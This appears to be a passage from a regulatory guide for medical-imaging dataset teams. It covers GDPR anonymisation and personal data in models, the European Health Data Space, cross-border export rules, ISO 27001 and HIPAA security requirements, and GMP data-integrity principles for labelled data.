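Article 89 requires safeguards in return for these research privileges. The team should use anonymous data if that is good enough, pseudonymised data if it isn't, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. Depending on the risk, the EDPB's draft adds measures such as ethical oversight, confidentiality agreements and a secure computing environment.

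Before using health data on a large scale, the controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment. The assessment describes the planned use, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to patients and the measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the national authority before starting.

### Why de-identified data can still be personal

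Data counts as anonymous under the GDPR only if the chance of identifying someone from it is insignificant, though not necessarily zero, taking into account every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) define identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even if their name is unknown.

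After a team applies HIPAA's Safe Harbor checklist, the diagnoses, drugs, test results and lengths of stay left in a record may together match only one person in the country. An insurer with its own copy of the claims could identify that person.

HIPAA's expert determination is closer to the European test than Safe Harbor is, but the expert may count a contract or the recipient's lack of motive to re-identify patients as lowering the risk. The EDPB cautions against relying on lack of motive, which is hard to prove and can change, and accepts contractual bans only as a supplement to technical measures. One identifiable patient makes the whole dataset personal data unless the team handles that patient's record separately.

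In September 2024, France's data protection authority fined Cegedim Santé, which sells software to doctors, €800,000 for using health data without authorisation. The company had passed on patient records for studies and regarded them as anonymous because they contained no names. But each patient of a given doctor had a unique code that let anyone with the records follow that patient over time, so the authority treated the records as pseudonymised.

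### The three criteria for anonymity

The EDPB's July draft sets out three criteria and was open for public comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record with other data about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion about a specific person that could affect them, unless it would follow from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

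Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, and data that fails one needs further analysis. Nearly every collection of scans will fail the first, because no two scans are alike. The team then has to find out whether anyone who might obtain the scans could use them to single out a patient, perhaps with software like the network Packhäuser's group built to match chest X-rays.

In one of the draft's examples, a research institute holds a table of patients' sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis, and has deleted the original records. Someone who knew those personal details about a neighbour, and that she was in the table, could link her entry to her. The institute lists everyone who might obtain the table, including its own staff, accidental recipients, hackers and public authorities, and concludes that none of them would know who is in it. It couldn't rely on that reasoning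 if it posted the table online, where neighbours could read it.

### EDPS v SRB

In 2018 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could link to a name. Some commenters complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, partly because the EDPS hadn't examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

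The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the appeal, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, on 4 September 2025. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which the Court interprets in line with the GDPR. The Court held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but might not be personal data for Deloitte if it couldn't undo the coding or identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other data. The EDPS, supported by the EDPB, had argued for a stricter view.

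The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arises when the controller collects the data, and the data was personal then. The Court also said that if a recipient passes coded data to somebody who has reasonable means of identifying the people in it, the data is personal both for that transfer and for any later processing by the new holder.

A university that receives coded scans for its own study can now make a good argument that the scans aren't personal data when the university holds them. This is roughly what Mackenzie and colleagues mean by "anonymised in context". The hospital must still tell patients who may receive the scans.

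The judgment is less helpful to a labelling firm. Under the EDPB's draft, data is personal for a processor if it is personal for the controller, so if a hospital can identify the patients, the firm it hires is handling personal data even if it never sees the key. The EDPB reasons that hospitals could otherwise avoid the GDPR by outsourcing the work. This rule isn't in the judgment, and Deloitte was working under a contract with the SRB, so a court may yet disagree, but a firm would be unwise to rely on a court doing so.

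### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that whether information is personal would depend on who holds it. In February, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it departed from the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

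National governments seem to have listened. According to the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first compromise text dropped the new definition, along with a new definition of scientific research. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), on the policy blog Truth on the Market, describes a text of 21 May that also leaves out the new test for personal data. On 1 July, Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that the member drafting the European Parliament's position also opposed the change, and that governments still hadn't agreed on the package. The part of the Omnibus that amends the AI Act became law that month, but the GDPR part was still at an early stage, so dataset teams should plan on the existing definition.

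### When a model itself contains personal data

Deleting the training data doesn't necessarily end a team's duties, because the model may contain some of it. The EDPB's opinion of December 2024 concludes that authorities must judge case by case whether a model contains personal data. A voice generator tuned to imitate one person does. Other models may have "absorbed" details of the training data in their parameters, even if nobody designed them to. Such a model is anonymous only if the chance is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

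A network that returns the probability of a fracture from an X-ray can reveal little. But models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, so an attacker might be able to work out whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training set. This hardly matters for broken fingers, but it matters a great deal if everyone in the training set had HIV, because the attacker would learn the patient's diagnosis.

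A developer who claims that a model is anonymous needs records to prove it. Authorities will examine how the developer chose its sources, whether it pseudonymised and filtered the data, and whether its training method limits memorisation. One such method, differential privacy, adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. Authorities will also look for tests against known attacks, though passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. They may expect more of a model that anyone can use than of one open only to employees. If the records don't support the claim, the authority can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule.

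The opinion also covers models trained unlawfully. If the model contains personal data, a hospital that deploys it should have checked where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach. If the developer has truly anonymised the model, the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use, though the developer is still liable for the training. The opinion doesn't analyse Article 9, so its conclusions are less certain for health data.

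### The European Health Data Space

*Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which created the European Health Data Space, should eventually give teams a single procedure for obtaining records from many hospitals. It came into force in March 2025, but most of it doesn't apply yet. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EHDS Regulation*, each country must name a health data access body by 26 March 2027. Most categories of data will be available for reuse by March 2029, and a few others, such as data on factors that affect health, by March 2031.

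*The European Health Data Space* (de Barros, 2024) outlines the route that researchers will follow to train a model.

1. The team searches a public catalogue, in which hospitals and other data holders must describe their datasets.
2. It applies to the access body, stating its purpose and the data it needs. The permitted purposes include research and the training of algorithms for medical devices. Advertising and insurance discrimination are among the banned ones, as the non-profit group KEI (2026) notes. A team that wants pseudonymised data has to explain why anonymous data won't do.
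3. The access body decides, normally within three months, and issues a permit that sets out which data the team may use, for what purpose and for how long.
4. The data holders send the records to the access body, which combines them, removes anyone who has opted out, and pseudonymises or anonymises the rest.
5. The team works on the records in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that only authorised people can enter.
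6. The team takes out its results, but no personal data.

The last step matters most for AI because a team that trains a model inside the environment can take the model away only if it contains no personal data. The team will therefore need the kind of evidence the EDPB described in 2024. Labellers will also have to work inside the environment, because the team can't send them copies of pseudonymised scans.

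### Exporting data from Europe

The GDPR restricts the export of personal data from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Authorities count remote viewing as export. If a labeller in Manila opens a hospital's scan on a server in Frankfurt, the hospital has transferred the scan to the Philippines.

Sending health data abroad is simplest if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately. It has done so for Japan, South Korea, the UK, and American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. There is no such decision for India or the Philippines, where many labelling firms work. A hospital sending data to one of these firms would therefore usually sign standard contractual clauses with it, which the Commission published in 2021. Since a Court of Justice ruling in 2020, the hospital must also assess whether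 local law would stop the firm from complying with the clauses, for instance by giving the security services free access to its files. Encryption is the usual remedy, but labellers need to see the images unencrypted.

As a processor, the firm itself needs the hospital's permission to pass scans to subcontractors and must bind them to the same terms. These requirements are a problem for firms that rely on a changing crowd of freelancers.

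Certification may become another route. The EDPB adopted opinions in April on two sets of criteria for a certificate called Europrivacy, one of them for use in transfers, according to *Guidelines on data processing for scientific research* (2026) on the Icelandic government's website.

In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely and the company hadn't shown that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok has appealed.

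### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

American limits on sending data abroad are narrower than Europe's and concern national security. A Justice Department rule, in effect since 8 April 2025, restricts six countries' access to large collections of Americans' personal data. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists them as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for "bulk data"* gives the thresholds above which a collection counts as bulk.

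| Data about US persons | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Genomic data | 100 people |
| Other "omic" data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric data, such as facial images | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers, such as names with social security numbers | 100,000 people |

The DOJ's *Title 28* applies the lowest threshold when a collection combines several categories of data. The health records of 1,500 patients are therefore bulk data if they include photographs of the patients' faces.

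The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025) covers such data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". So a hospital that has de-identified 50,000 scans under HIPAA can sell them to a company in Boston but not to one in Shanghai. Healthcare Law Insights (2026) advises American health organisations that use offshore vendors or AI to treat the rule as a compliance requirement in addition to HIPAA.

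The rule also applies outside the six countries because it restricts access by "covered persons". According to Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, these include companies at least half owned by businesses in those countries, and individuals who work for covered companies. A labelling firm in Kuala Lumpur with a Chinese majority owner is covered, so the American customer has to ask who owns the firm and where its labellers live.

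The rule bans the sale or licensing of bulk data to a covered person. A labelling contract is a vendor agreement, which is lawful if the American company follows federal security requirements. These are meant to stop covered persons from seeing data that they could link to an individual, and it is hard to see how a firm could outline tumours on full scans under them. The rule bars covered persons from receiving bulk genomic data under vendor agreements altogether. If an American company sells bulk data to a buyer in any other foreign country, the contract must forbid resale to the six countries or to covered persons. The rule exempts some federally funded research and clinical trial data. A wilful violation can lead to prison.

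### China's export rules

China treats medical information as sensitive. Under its internet regulator's March 2024 provisions, a hospital or company that sends medical information on even one identifiable patient abroad generally needs either a standard contract filed with the regulator or an accredited certification. If it has exported the sensitive information of more than 10,000 people since 1 January of the current year, it needs a security assessment by the regulator. Data that the authorities classify as "important" needs an assessment whatever the number of people. Pseudonymised scans count as personal information, as they do for a European hospital that holds the key. A separate regime covers human genetic data, but its 2023 implementing rules exclude medical images.

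A foreign developer that wants Chinese scans labelled in India therefore depends on the Chinese hospital to complete the export procedure. Many will find it easier to hire labellers in China and train the model there.

The 2024 provisions exempt Chinese labelling firms from the export procedures when they receive personal data collected abroad, process it without adding any Chinese personal or important data, and send it back. The exemption covers only the data's return. A German hospital must still show that its scans will be safe in China, and an American developer with data on more than 10,000 patients must still meet the Justice Department's security requirements before the firm can access any images.

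## Information security under ISO 27001 and the HIPAA Security Rule

Privacy law determines who may have a scan, and whoever holds it must prevent anyone else from accessing it. For information security, dataset teams mostly deal with ISO/IEC 27001, a voluntary international standard, and the HIPAA Security Rule, which is US law. Both require an organisation to assess its own risks and be able to justify the safeguards it chooses, and neither prescribes a list of security products.

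### The cycle in ISO/IEC 27001

The current edition of ISO 27001 (ISO, 2022) is about 20 pages long and sets requirements for an information security management system (ISMS), a documented cycle of risk assessment, controls, audit and correction. The ISMS is meant to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. For a dataset team, this means outsiders can't see the scans, nobody changes the labels without permission, and the files are available when the team needs to retrain its model.

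The cycle starts when managers set the scope of the ISMS by deciding which offices, systems and activities it covers. They have to consider work that other organisations do for them. A company can include everything it does or only the platform that stores its images.

The organisation then lists its interested parties, such as the hospitals that supply scans, its customers and its regulators, and works out what each one requires, including by law or contract. If a hospital's contract requires its scans to stay in Germany, the organisation lists that requirement and decides whether the ISMS will address it. An amendment from February 2024 also requires organisations to consider whether climate change is relevant, though it rarely is for an image archive.

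Before assessing risks, the organisation sets criteria for scoring them and for how much risk it will accept. The method must give comparable results when the assessment is repeated. For each risk, the organisation estimates the likelihood and the consequences, and names an owner who is accountable for it.

The organisation then chooses controls for the risks that it won't accept. These can come from any source, but it must compare them with Annex A, a reference list of 93 controls, to check that it hasn't overlooked anything. The list has 37 organisational controls, 8 that concern people, 14 physical and 34 technological. Some, such as masking data and deleting information that is no longer needed, suit dataset work very well. Others, such as protecting cables, mostly concern whoever runs the building.

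The result is the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the organisation needs, the reason for each, and whether each is in place yet. It must also justify leaving out any of the 93 controls in Annex A. Companies don't have to implement all of them, though they often assume they do. They must, however, carry out every part of the cycle.

### One risk followed through the cycle

Suppose a company holds 60,000 chest scans from four hospitals and pays an outside firm to outline the nodules. The firm's 40 labellers work from home. The company's security manager worries that a labeller with a slow connection will download a batch of scans to a laptop that is then stolen.

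The company scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and acts on anything above 8. The standard lets the company choose this scale. Labellers have asked for offline copies before, so the likelihood is 3. A batch contains thousands of patients' scans, so the consequence is 5, and the score is 15. The head of data operations becomes the risk's owner.

Doing the labelling in-house would remove the risk, but the company can't afford that, so it moves the labellers to a browser-based scan viewer with no download button. It also rewrites the firm's contract to ban local copies. Part of its Statement of Applicability now looks like this.

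| Control in Annex A | Included? | Reason | In place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.20 Security in supplier agreements | Yes | The labelling firm must ban local copies | Yes |
| 6.7 Remote working | Yes | Labellers work from home | Yes |
| 8.3 Information access restriction | Yes | Labellers need only the scans assigned to them | Yes |
| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Yes | The viewer must block downloads | Yes |
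| 8.15 Logging | Yes | The company must be able to trace exports | From June |
| 8.30 Outsourced development | No | The company writes all its own software | Not applicable |

A labeller could still photograph the screen. The company thinks this is about as likely as a download was, but it would expose a few scans instead of thousands. The company therefore lowers the consequence rating to 2, which brings the risk score down to 6, and the head of data operations signs to accept the remaining risk.

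In September, an internal auditor checks whether the controls work. She may be an employee, but she has to be impartial, so she can't be the person who set up the viewer. She finds that three of the 40 accounts can still export files, because an engineer switched the feature on for an urgent project and forgot to switch it off.

Besides switching it off, the company has to deal with the consequences, find the cause, and look for the same problem elsewhere. The logs show two downloaded batches, which the labellers delete, but the logs go back only to June, so the company can't rule out earlier downloads. The cause was that any engineer could grant export rights without approval. The company introduces approvals that expire after a week, and the auditor returns three months later to check whether the fix has worked.

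Senior managers must also review the whole ISMS at planned intervals, looking at audit results, feedback from the hospitals and changes in the risks. They might ask whether a score of 6 was too optimistic. The company repeats the risk assessment on a schedule and whenever something significant changes, such as the labelling firm.

### Certification

A company's certification body cannot also advise it on building the ISMS. The first audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the scope, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, and judge whether the company is ready for stage two. In stage two, usually some weeks later, they interview staff and sample evidence that the company does what its documents describe. At the company with the chest scans, they might ask for the labelling firm's contract and every export approval from one month.

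A major failure, such as never having done an internal audit, delays the certificate until the company fixes it. If the auditors can't confirm the fix within six months, they have to repeat stage two. For a minor failure, they normally accept a plan to fix it.

An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the company's information security management system, and carry out a fuller renewal audit before the certificate expires. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops maintaining the system. Certificates for the previous edition, from 2013, have not been valid since 31 October 2025, though some suppliers' websites may still display them.

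### What a certificate proves

An ISO 27001 certificate is good evidence that an organisation had a working security management system, within a stated scope, when the auditors visited. A buyer should read the scope first, because a certificate that covers only the hosting of an image platform in Dublin doesn't cover the people in Manila who label the images. The buyer can also ask for the Statement of Applicability, which shows which controls the company left out or hasn't yet put in place. Many companies share it only under a confidentiality agreement.

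Certified companies do get hacked, and their levels of security can be quite different because each decides how much risk to accept. If the company with the chest scans had set its limit for acceptable risk at 16 instead of 8, it could have accepted the laptop risk without reducing it. Auditors can challenge criteria that make no sense, but the standard sets no maximum score. They also work from samples, and could easily miss three accounts out of 40.

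An ISO 27001 certificate is not evidence that a company's data is good or lawfully obtained. A certified company could securely hold 100,000 scans that it had no right to take, all from one wealthy suburb and labelled by people who had never learned to read an X-ray. Annex A does include controls on identifying legal requirements and protecting personal information, so an auditor will ask how the company keeps track of privacy law. But the auditor doesn't rule on whether a particular hospital needed its patients' authorisation.

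"Integrity" can also mislead people. ISO's example of a risk to integrity is an employee accidentally deleting a row while processing a file. A wrong diagnosis that has been in the file unchanged since the first day is not an integrity problem in this sense.

### The HIPAA Security Rule

The Security Rule applies to electronic PHI held by covered entities and business associates, so it doesn't bind a university that receives a limited data set for its own research. A hospital may therefore ask the university for an ISO 27001 certificate.

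The HIPAA Security Rule (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*) divides its safeguards into three groups. Administrative safeguards cover policies, staff and contracts; physical safeguards cover buildings and equipment; and technical safeguards cover information systems. Each group contains standards that everyone subject to the rule must meet, and most standards have more detailed measures labeled either "required" or "addressable".

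| Safeguards | Examples of required measures | Examples of addressable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Risk analysis; penalties for staff who break the rules; data backup plan | Checks before staff get access; protection from malicious software |
| Physical | Removing PHI from drives before reuse | Recording who moves equipment, and where |
| Technical | A separate login for each user; emergency access | Automatic logoff; encryption |

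The risk analysis has to cover all the electronic PHI that the organisation creates, receives, maintains or transmits, whereas a company seeking an ISO certificate can choose its scope. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), which proposes revisions to the rule, explains that a thorough analysis already involves listing the organisation's systems and tracing how PHI moves through them. A dataset team has to include copies on training servers, batches exported by contractors, and the backups of both.

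The organisation must then reduce the risks to a "reasonable and appropriate level", taking into account its size, its technical capabilities, the cost of the measures and the probability of harm. A four-person start-up can therefore comply with simpler measures than a hospital chain. Both must keep their documentation for six years.

Suppose the four hospitals are American, the company is their business associate, and the scans are PHI. The company needs a business associate agreement with each hospital and with the labelling firm, which becomes a business associate too. The hospitals don't need their own agreements with the firm. The firm must give each of the 40 labellers a separate login. The company and the firm must both be able to record and examine activity in the systems that hold the scans. The current rule doesn't strictly require anyone to encrypt the laptop.

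### Required and addressable measures

An organisation must implement every required measure. For each addressable measure, it must assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances, and implement it if so. Otherwise, it must document why not and adopt an equivalent alternative if that is reasonable. Addressable measures are therefore not optional, but according to Faegre Drinker's *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Updates*, the Office for Civil Rights has found that many organisations interpret them as optional.

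The HIPAA Security Rule leaves organisations room to decide how they encrypt data. In 2012 and 2013, the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center lost an unencrypted laptop and two unencrypted USB drives, with information on about 35,000 people. HHS fined it $4.3 million. In January 2021, a federal appeals court threw out the penalty, partly because MD Anderson had an encryption policy, had supplied encryption tools and had trained its staff. The court held that the rule required the centre to implement "a mechanism" for encryption, which it had done, but did not require it to guarantee that every device was encrypted.

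Most organisations have a better reason to encrypt laptops. If stolen data was properly encrypted, HIPAA doesn't require them to notify patients of the breach, which saves them the expense and embarrassment of telling thousands of people that someone has their scans.

### The January 2025 proposal

HHS published its proposal on 6 January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, citing a sharp rise in attacks. HHS's web page *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* reports that large breaches rose by 102% between 2018 and 2023 and affected more than 167 million people in 2023.

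The proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable measures and make nearly all of them compulsory. Morgan Lewis' *HHS Proposes Major 2025 Update to HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) quotes HHS's view that compliance with addressable measures "is not—and should not be—optional". Organisations would have to encrypt electronic PHI in storage and in transit, with limited exceptions. HHS argues that this would be a smaller change than it seems, because most software includes encryption and most organisations should already be using it.

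They would also need multi-factor login, which requires more than a password. Organisations with older software could be exempt if they had a written plan to replace it, and there would be other exceptions for emergencies and many FDA-authorised devices. HHS also wants to replace the word "implement" with "deploy" for technical safeguards, to make clear that the technology must be running and that a written policy isn't enough. MD Anderson's argument would be much harder to make under that wording.

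Other parts of the proposal would affect dataset teams in their daily work. An organisation would have to:

- record in real time whenever anyone creates, opens, copies or deletes electronic PHI
- keep an inventory of its technology and a map of how PHI moves through it, and update both at least yearly
- scan for vulnerabilities every six months and hire a qualified person to attempt a break-in every year
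- audit its own compliance every year

The requirement for business associates may be hardest on small labelling firms. According to HHS's fact sheet, a business associate would need each year an expert's written analysis of its systems and a written certification that the analysis is accurate. A subcontractor would have to give the same documents to the business associate that hired it.

Law firms describe the proposal's treatment of AI differently, but their accounts are compatible. Frost Brown Todd's *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Requires AI Governance* reports that HHS would expect organisations to list AI software trained on electronic PHI in the new inventory. According to LexBlog's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* (2025), they would also have to assess how much PHI the AI system can access and who receives its output. McGuireWoods notes that HHS asked for comments on AI instead of proposing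 specific protections. A server holding PHI for AI training would therefore have to meet the same general requirements as any other server, with no extra requirements for AI.

### Why the proposal is still only a proposal

HHS had planned to issue a final rule in May 2026. In the summer it moved the target to July 2027 and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, changed the status from "final rule stage" to "long-term actions". LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, says the new status means HHS doesn't expect to act within the next 12 months. The existing rule stays in force. HHS's November 2026 amendments concern the Privacy Rule and don't affect the Security Rule or this timetable.

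*The Security Snooze Button* (2026), from the EHR Association, the trade body for makers of health record software, reports that the proposed rule drew more than 4,700 public comments. Many objected to the cost, and the head of the Office for Civil Rights has acknowledged that concern while stressing that breaches are costly too. Commenters generally supported encryption and multi-factor login but wanted more exceptions and more time. Organisations would have 240 days from publication to comply with most of the rule, and the association wants at least 18 months for the most demanding parts. It also objects that the definition of a relevant system is so broad that it could cover a whole company because one part handles PHI, which would matter to a labelling firm that also works for, say, car makers.

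The proposed encryption requirement would make organisations follow "prevailing cryptographic standards". In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association complains that HHS doesn't name these standards, and notes that HHS has cited specific federal publications in its guidance on breaches.

Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will finalise only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Encryption and multi-factor login seem most likely to survive, since even critics of the proposal largely support them. If HHS met the July 2027 target and kept its timetable, compliance would be due around March 2028. A dataset team has little reason to wait until then to encrypt its training copies, but paying for the yearly expert certification now would be premature.

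### Privacy and health standards, SOC 2 and HITRUST

ISO/IEC 27701 covers the management of personal information, including matters that ISO/IEC 27001 barely covers, such as how an organisation handles requests to erase personal data. It used to be an extension of ISO/IEC 27001. The certification body DNV explains in *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released* that the edition of 14 October 2025 stands alone, so an organisation can now be certified for privacy without an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. An ISO/IEC 27701 certificate is not an official GDPR certificate, and a data protection authority can still find that the holder broke the law.

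ISO 27799 gives guidance on applying the ISO security controls in health care, where strict security can hurt patients, for example by locking a doctor out of a record in an emergency. Organisations generally use it alongside ISO/IEC 27001 and don't get a separate certificate for it.

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accountancy firm examines a company's controls against the institute's criteria and writes a report. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and any failures. In the laptop example, a Type 2 report might list the three accounts that could export files, which an ISO certificate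 would not.

HITRUST is a private American organisation whose framework combines requirements from HIPAA, ISO/IEC 27001 and other sources. An outside assessor tests a company, and HITRUST reviews the results and issues the certificate. The most thorough certificate lasts two years, and the lighter ones last one.

| Scheme | Subject | What the customer sees | Usual life |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Security management | Certificate and scope | Three years, with yearly audits |
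| ISO/IEC 27701 | Privacy management | Certificate and scope | Three years, with yearly audits |
| ISO 27799 | Security controls in health care | Nothing separate | Not applicable |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether chosen controls worked | Detailed report | Customers usually expect a new one each year |
| HITRUST | Security, with a health care emphasis | Certificate, and a report if the company shares it | One or two years |

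Buyers ask for several of these partly out of habit and partly because each covers something different. European customers tend to know ISO certificates, while American hospitals are more used to SOC 2 and HITRUST, and purchasing departments seldom have time to work out whether they are equivalent. An ISO certificate shows that a company has a system for finding and correcting its own weaknesses, and a SOC 2 report shows whether particular controls worked last year. Neither was designed around HIPAA, so an American hospital may want HITRUST as well. A company that also holds the AI management certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, can manage it in the same cycle as ISO 27001, since ISO gives its management standards a common structure.

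A hospital can't accept a security certification in place of a business associate agreement. However, under a US law of January 2021, when HHS decides on a penalty it must consider whether the organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. The law refers to federal guidance on cybersecurity and to other recognised programmes, but it's less clear whether an ISO certificate would count. A company hoping for leniency would need to show that it actually used the practices, so its logs and audit records would be more useful than the certificate.

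## Good manufacturing practice and quality systems applied to datasets

Security rules protect records from leaks and tampering. Drug makers also have to prove that their records are true, because the records are much of the evidence that a medicine is fit to sell.

### What GMP is for

Nobody can see whether an injection is sterile, and a factory can't test every vial because the test uses up the vial. For a large batch, the standard test takes 20 vials. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, the chance that the sample includes one is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Regulators therefore require the factory to control the whole process, including the air, the equipment and the staff's training, and to record each step as it happens.

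These requirements make up good manufacturing practice (GMP). The main US rules are Parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. European inspectors use the guidelines in EudraLex Volume 4. GMP is one of the "good practice" regimes for medicines, known together as GxP, which also include good laboratory practice for animal safety studies and good clinical practice for trials.

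American law treats a drug made outside these rules as "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a small drug maker in Michigan, is an early case involving AI. Inspectors found insects in the factory and learned that the company had sold batches without testing them for microbes. The company had also used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records without properly checking the results. When inspectors told the company it should have validated its process before selling anything, it replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement.

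The FDA responded that an authorised person in the company's quality unit, the department that approves or rejects each batch, must review and clear whatever an AI agent produces. The agency doesn't prohibit AI in this work, but according to DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), it expects companies to validate any AI they use for GxP purposes and to keep the evidence in their quality records.

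### When GMP reaches a dataset

GMP applies to a dataset when the quality of a medicine depends on a model built or tested with it. The clearest example is a camera that inspects vials. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from the drug industry's international federation, notes that some countries require inspection of every filled injectable product. Conventional inspection software rejects many good vials, and deep learning can reduce this waste. But a model trained on mislabelled photographs may pass a vial with glass in it. The factory has to show GMP inspectors that the model works, and its main evidence is the labelled test photographs.

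A model can inform the decision to release a batch of tablets, for example by predicting from sensor readings how fast they will dissolve. If the quality unit relies on that prediction, the team must be able to trace each value in the dataset to the batch record it came from. The same model carries less risk if the factory uses it only to plan production runs.

A data company that has never made a medicine can take on GMP duties by contract. The drug maker remains responsible for the drug whatever it outsources, and the FDA regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. The drug maker therefore sets out each side's duties in a quality agreement, then audits the supplier. An agreement for labelled vial photographs might look like this.

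| Subject | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Definitions | The drug maker writes the defect definitions, and the supplier can't alter them |
| Staff | The supplier tests each labeller on known examples and keeps the results |
| Errors | The supplier reports a labelling error within two working days and looks for the cause |
| Changes | The supplier gives notice before changing its software, site or subcontractors |
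| Records | The supplier keeps every label's history for an agreed period |
| Audits | The drug maker may visit, read the records and interview labellers |

A regulator would pursue the drug maker first if the dataset's labels turned out to be unreliable. The supplier would face a claim for breach of contract and probably lose the customer.

GMP does not apply to most diagnostic imaging datasets. A collection of mammograms used to train cancer detection software is not used to make medicines, even if a drug company owns it. GMP also does not usually apply to drug discovery data. Diagnostic and manufacturing datasets raise nearly opposite legal problems because, as IFPMA points out, manufacturing data is largely not personal. A photograph of a vial, for example, raises no question of patient consent. Photographs of a patient's engineered immune cells are an exception because they are both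 health data and manufacturing records.

The term "good manufacturing practice" (GMP) can itself cause confusion. US law has used "current good manufacturing practice" (cGMP) for its medical device quality rules as well as its drug rules, although the two are separate regulations. A supplier whose customer asks for "cGMP data" should find out whether the customer makes drugs or devices. Good machine learning practice, a set of principles from device regulators, isn't part of GMP.

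### The data integrity principles

Inspectors judge whether records are attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, a set of principles known as ALCOA. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. These principles apply to the label on a vial photograph as follows.

| Principle | In practice |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies the person who chose the label and the camera that took the photograph |
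| Legible | Someone who never worked on the project can read the label and its codes |
| Contemporaneous | The software saves the label, with the time, when the labeller chooses it |
| Original | The team keeps the first image file and the first label, or a verified copy |
| Accurate | The label is correct |
| Complete | The team also keeps rejected photographs and failed tests |
| Consistent | Times run in order, and a category means the same thing throughout |
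| Enduring | The record survives changes of software and staff |
| Available | The team can produce the record when an inspector asks |

These principles are stricter than "integrity" in ISO/IEC 27001. A label that was wrong from the start fails them because it isn't accurate. A correct label can also fail, for example when five people share one login and nobody can tell which of them chose it.

### Correcting one label

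Suppose a labeller marks a dark speck in a vial as a harmless air bubble. Two weeks later, a laboratory opens the vial and finds glass. A senior inspector corrects the label, and the software adds the change to the audit trail, an automatic log of who did what to each record.

| | First entry | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Air bubble, accept | Glass particle, reject |
| Who | Ana Horvat, labeller | Tom Reid, senior inspector |
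| When | 3 March 2026, 10:14 | 19 March 2026, 15:42 |
| Why | First reading | Glass found on opening, laboratory report 311 |
| Approved by | Not required | Mei Tan, quality unit, 20 March 2026, 09:05 |

The American rules for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, require a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of every entry, change and deletion. Changes must not obscure earlier values, and the trail must be kept as long as the record itself. Part 11 doesn't require a reason for each change. Under the European counterpart, Annex 11 to the GMP guidelines, companies should document the reason for changing or deleting GMP data and review their audit trails regularly, but they can decide from a risk assessment whether a system needs an automatic trail. A company that sells in both markets therefore needs an audit trail that meets Part 11 and also records the reason for each change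 or deletion.

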